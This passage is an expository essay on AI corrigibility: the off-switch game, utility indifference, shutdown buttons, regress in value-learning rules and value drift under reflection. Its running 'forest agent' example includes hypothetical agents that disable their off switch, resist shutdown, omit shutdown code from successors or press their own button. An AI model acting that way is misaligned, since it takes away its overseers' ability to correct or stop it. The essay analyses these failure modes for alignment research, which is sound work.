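Here r is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Learning shrinks σ² and with it the first term, but the second term remains if the human still sometimes overrules the agent by mistake. It is sometimes right for an agent not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

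Designers can't fix this by making the agent permanently unsure of everything. An agent with too little confidence stops to ask when it should act, and a completely uncertain one can't tell which options are worth proposing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper doesn't settle what happens when the same agent and human interact repeatedly, as they would over a long horizon.

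### Why deference fades

An agent may resist shutdown before it is confident in its plan. Arbital describes an agent that avoids being shut down, learns everything it can about the right goal, and then pursues it alone. Suppose the forest agent disables its switch and studies people until it can judge its plan correctly 99.9% of the time. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.999 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.001 × 20, or about 5.99, compared with 5.3 for deferring to the human who errs 5% of the time. So an agent that is just 60% sure of its plan today may disable its switch because it expects to know better later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which their game excludes by making the human's decision the only source of information.

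An agent designed to believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people would have no reason to defer when they use the off switch, because it would expect to learn nothing about the goal from that either.

Defenders of value learning can reply that once an agent has really learned what people want, it no longer needs an off switch. Arbital accepts this, provided the agent's rule for learning leads to the right answer. But designers want an off switch because they might have got that rule wrong.

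The other reply is that a long-lived agent may never finish learning. It might be 99% sure about fungus but only 60% sure about a newly discovered organism, so each such discovery gives it a new reason to ask people. This helps, but people also find unfamiliar questions harder. If they are wrong about the new organism 30% of the time, the agent will stop asking at 82% confidence instead of 97.4%. Restored copies of the designers might judge better than their descendants, though the agent would still have to explain the organism to them.

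*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this work that deference depends on whether the agent's confidence is accurate and on where else it can get the same information. It also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Designers may therefore have to trade off how well an agent serves people against how reliably people can switch it off.

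### The rule for revision can be wrong

An agent may be uncertain about part of its goal and still be wrongly certain about the rest. The blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example from the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. An AI built to satisfy human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

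*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. They assume that they can correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It will update on the evidence, but it will resist being switched off because that would prevent it from drugging people.

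In both examples the rule for learning stays fixed and has results its designers didn't intend. The agent then protects the rule just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function. If the rule gives zero probability to the idea that animal suffering matters, the agent can't learn that beetles matter, because updating never raises a probability that starts at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to inverse reward design, which works well only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates.

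Designers could add a second rule for revising the first. But that rule might also be wrong, and so might a third rule for revising the second. The regress has to stop somewhere. It can stop at a rule that nobody may change, at people outside the agent who can change any of its rules, or at the agent's own judgment.

### Accepting correction from outside

Corrigibility is the option that relies on people to revise the agent's values. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these behaviors in any agents it creates. A corrigible agent would let its programmers correct its rule for learning as well as its current goal.

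To study a simple case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button. They want it to:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
4. build only successors that also obey it;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

The obvious design gives the agent points for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose running normally is worth 10 points to the forest agent, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 3, preventing the press gains the agent 3.5 points on average. If shutting down is worth 15, causing the press gains it 2.5. If shutting down is worth 10, the agent has no preference. But if it then finds a valuable seed bank and running becomes worth 12, it again has a reason to prevent the press.

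To keep the balance as circumstances change, the designers can add a compensation term, a method called utility indifference:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its ordinary utility, N.
- If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility, S, plus f.
- f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody does)

The agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to prevent or cause the press. When someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

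An agent that doesn't care about the button also doesn't care whether its successors have one. Suppose the forest agent is writing software for a fleet of drones, and adding shutdown code would lower its ordinary utility by 0.001 points. It leaves the code out, even if S gives an enormous penalty for drones that nobody can stop, because f offsets the penalty. Over a million redesigns, the agent would protect its ordinary goal, but nothing in the design protects the button, so it would drop its shutdown behaviour the first time that keeping it was slightly inconvenient.

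The compensation can also lead the agent to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and f gives it the same amount if it is. By this calculation, the arm raises the agent's expected payoff by 5, though it doesn't affect the coin.

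Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they find the problem with successors harder. They don't recommend adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a motive to mislead its programmers will look for a method that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Newer designs

More recent proposals try to make agents more robustly willing to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that compares only histories of the same length. Suppose that guarding its shutdown button takes 5% of the agent's effort. Whether it compares two histories of ten years or two of a hundred, the one without guarding is better. Guarding only makes a longer history more likely, and the agent never counts that as a benefit. The agent might still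 resist a change of goal, since the change leaves the history the same length, so people might have to shut it down first.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that uses an AI's own conditional predictions and is meant to make the AI accept updates whatever its goal. The paper claims that the method meets the first three items and the last item on Soares and colleagues' list, and that an extension deals with successors. The off-switch game, by contrast, works only for an agent that is already trying to serve a human.

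*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces an agent's single utility function with five, in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and a limited reward for the task. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in one round of the off-switch game. For agents that create other agents, it proves that the probability of a violation stays within a limit if errors in learning and planning are small. The second proof assumes discounting, so it may provide little assurance about an agent's behavior after a million years.

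A strict order of priority also has the same drawback here as it did for fire protection and pest control. If the agent can always make its switch a little more accessible, it may never start work on the forest. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste valuable resources checking it repeatedly.

*The Veto Variable* still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. Even a solution wouldn't keep the agent's values fixed, because the stability of a corrigible agent's goal depends on the people who can change it. If the mining company took control, the agent would help it too, unless the designers had found a way to specify whose corrections count. That specification would be another fixed rule that could be wrong.

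### Settling on the wrong values

The remaining way to stop the regress is to let the agent judge its own rules and revise them until it no longer wants to. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong warns that this test is self-referential. The process ends when the agent judges its current values good by those same values. Its original values are not used to judge the result, so a terrible set of values could pass.

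Armstrong argues that mistakes also make false convergence more likely. Suppose someone wants to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. These values often conflict, and balancing them is hard. If she ever drops one, the conflict disappears, and she then has little reason to restore the lost value.

The effect could be large over a long period. Suppose an agent starts with ten values, and each has a 0.1% chance per round of reflection of dropping out for good. After 1,000 rounds, the agent will have lost about six of them on average. The four or so that remain can conflict in only about six pairs, down from 45, so the agent would look more coherent than before and would probably report that its reflection had gone well.

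Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reducing errors, specifying most of the values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, and identifying signs of a bad outcome so the agent can avoid it. A commenter suggested that resolving an inconsistency should never make an agent's morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had proposed something similar. An agent that dropped six of its ten values would violate this rule. But another commenter pointed out that people also simplify their morality when they stop applying different moral rules to different races, an improvement the rule would block.

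Some commenters doubted that values should converge at all. One suggested that people should decide how change should happen instead of choosing an end state. Another added that events shouldn't change faster than people's valuations of them, so that a changing society gets roughly what it wants at each point. For the forest agent, this would mean limiting how far the forest could change in a generation, though small approved changes could still add up.

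### Goals that needn't survive reflection

Designers could also aim for an agent that behaves well as long as it doesn't examine its values too closely, and then try to keep it from doing so. This is unreflective alignment, as opposed to reflective alignment, which would survive any amount of examination.

The argument for unreflective alignment is that reflective alignment may be too hard to achieve. If the agent will settle on its values permanently, designers have to get them almost exactly right. If they want a corrigible agent instead, its willingness to accept correction has to survive the agent's own reflection, and work on shutdown buttons suggests that this willingness could be fragile. Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, so designers can improve it gradually. Much of today's safety training is of this kind. It makes a model behave well more often and makes bad behaviour harder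 to provoke, but it doesn't establish what the model would value after long reflection.

An agent can function for a while with conflicting moral views, as people do. People often don't try to reconcile theirs, and most still do useful work. Many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it, even though they say the method shouldn't matter. Those who try to resolve such conflicts sometimes adopt a simple principle with extreme consequences. An AI that did the same might reach conclusions its designers never expected.

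The weakness is that some thoughts have to stay off limits, and a capable planner may eventually reconsider its final goal along with its plans. Lucassen and colleagues tried to measure this risk in 2024. If the forest agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reconsidering its final goal each year, it would have an even chance of going about 6,900 years without doing so. That would be long enough for an agent that people use for a few decades while they look for something better, but it is less than 1% of a million years.
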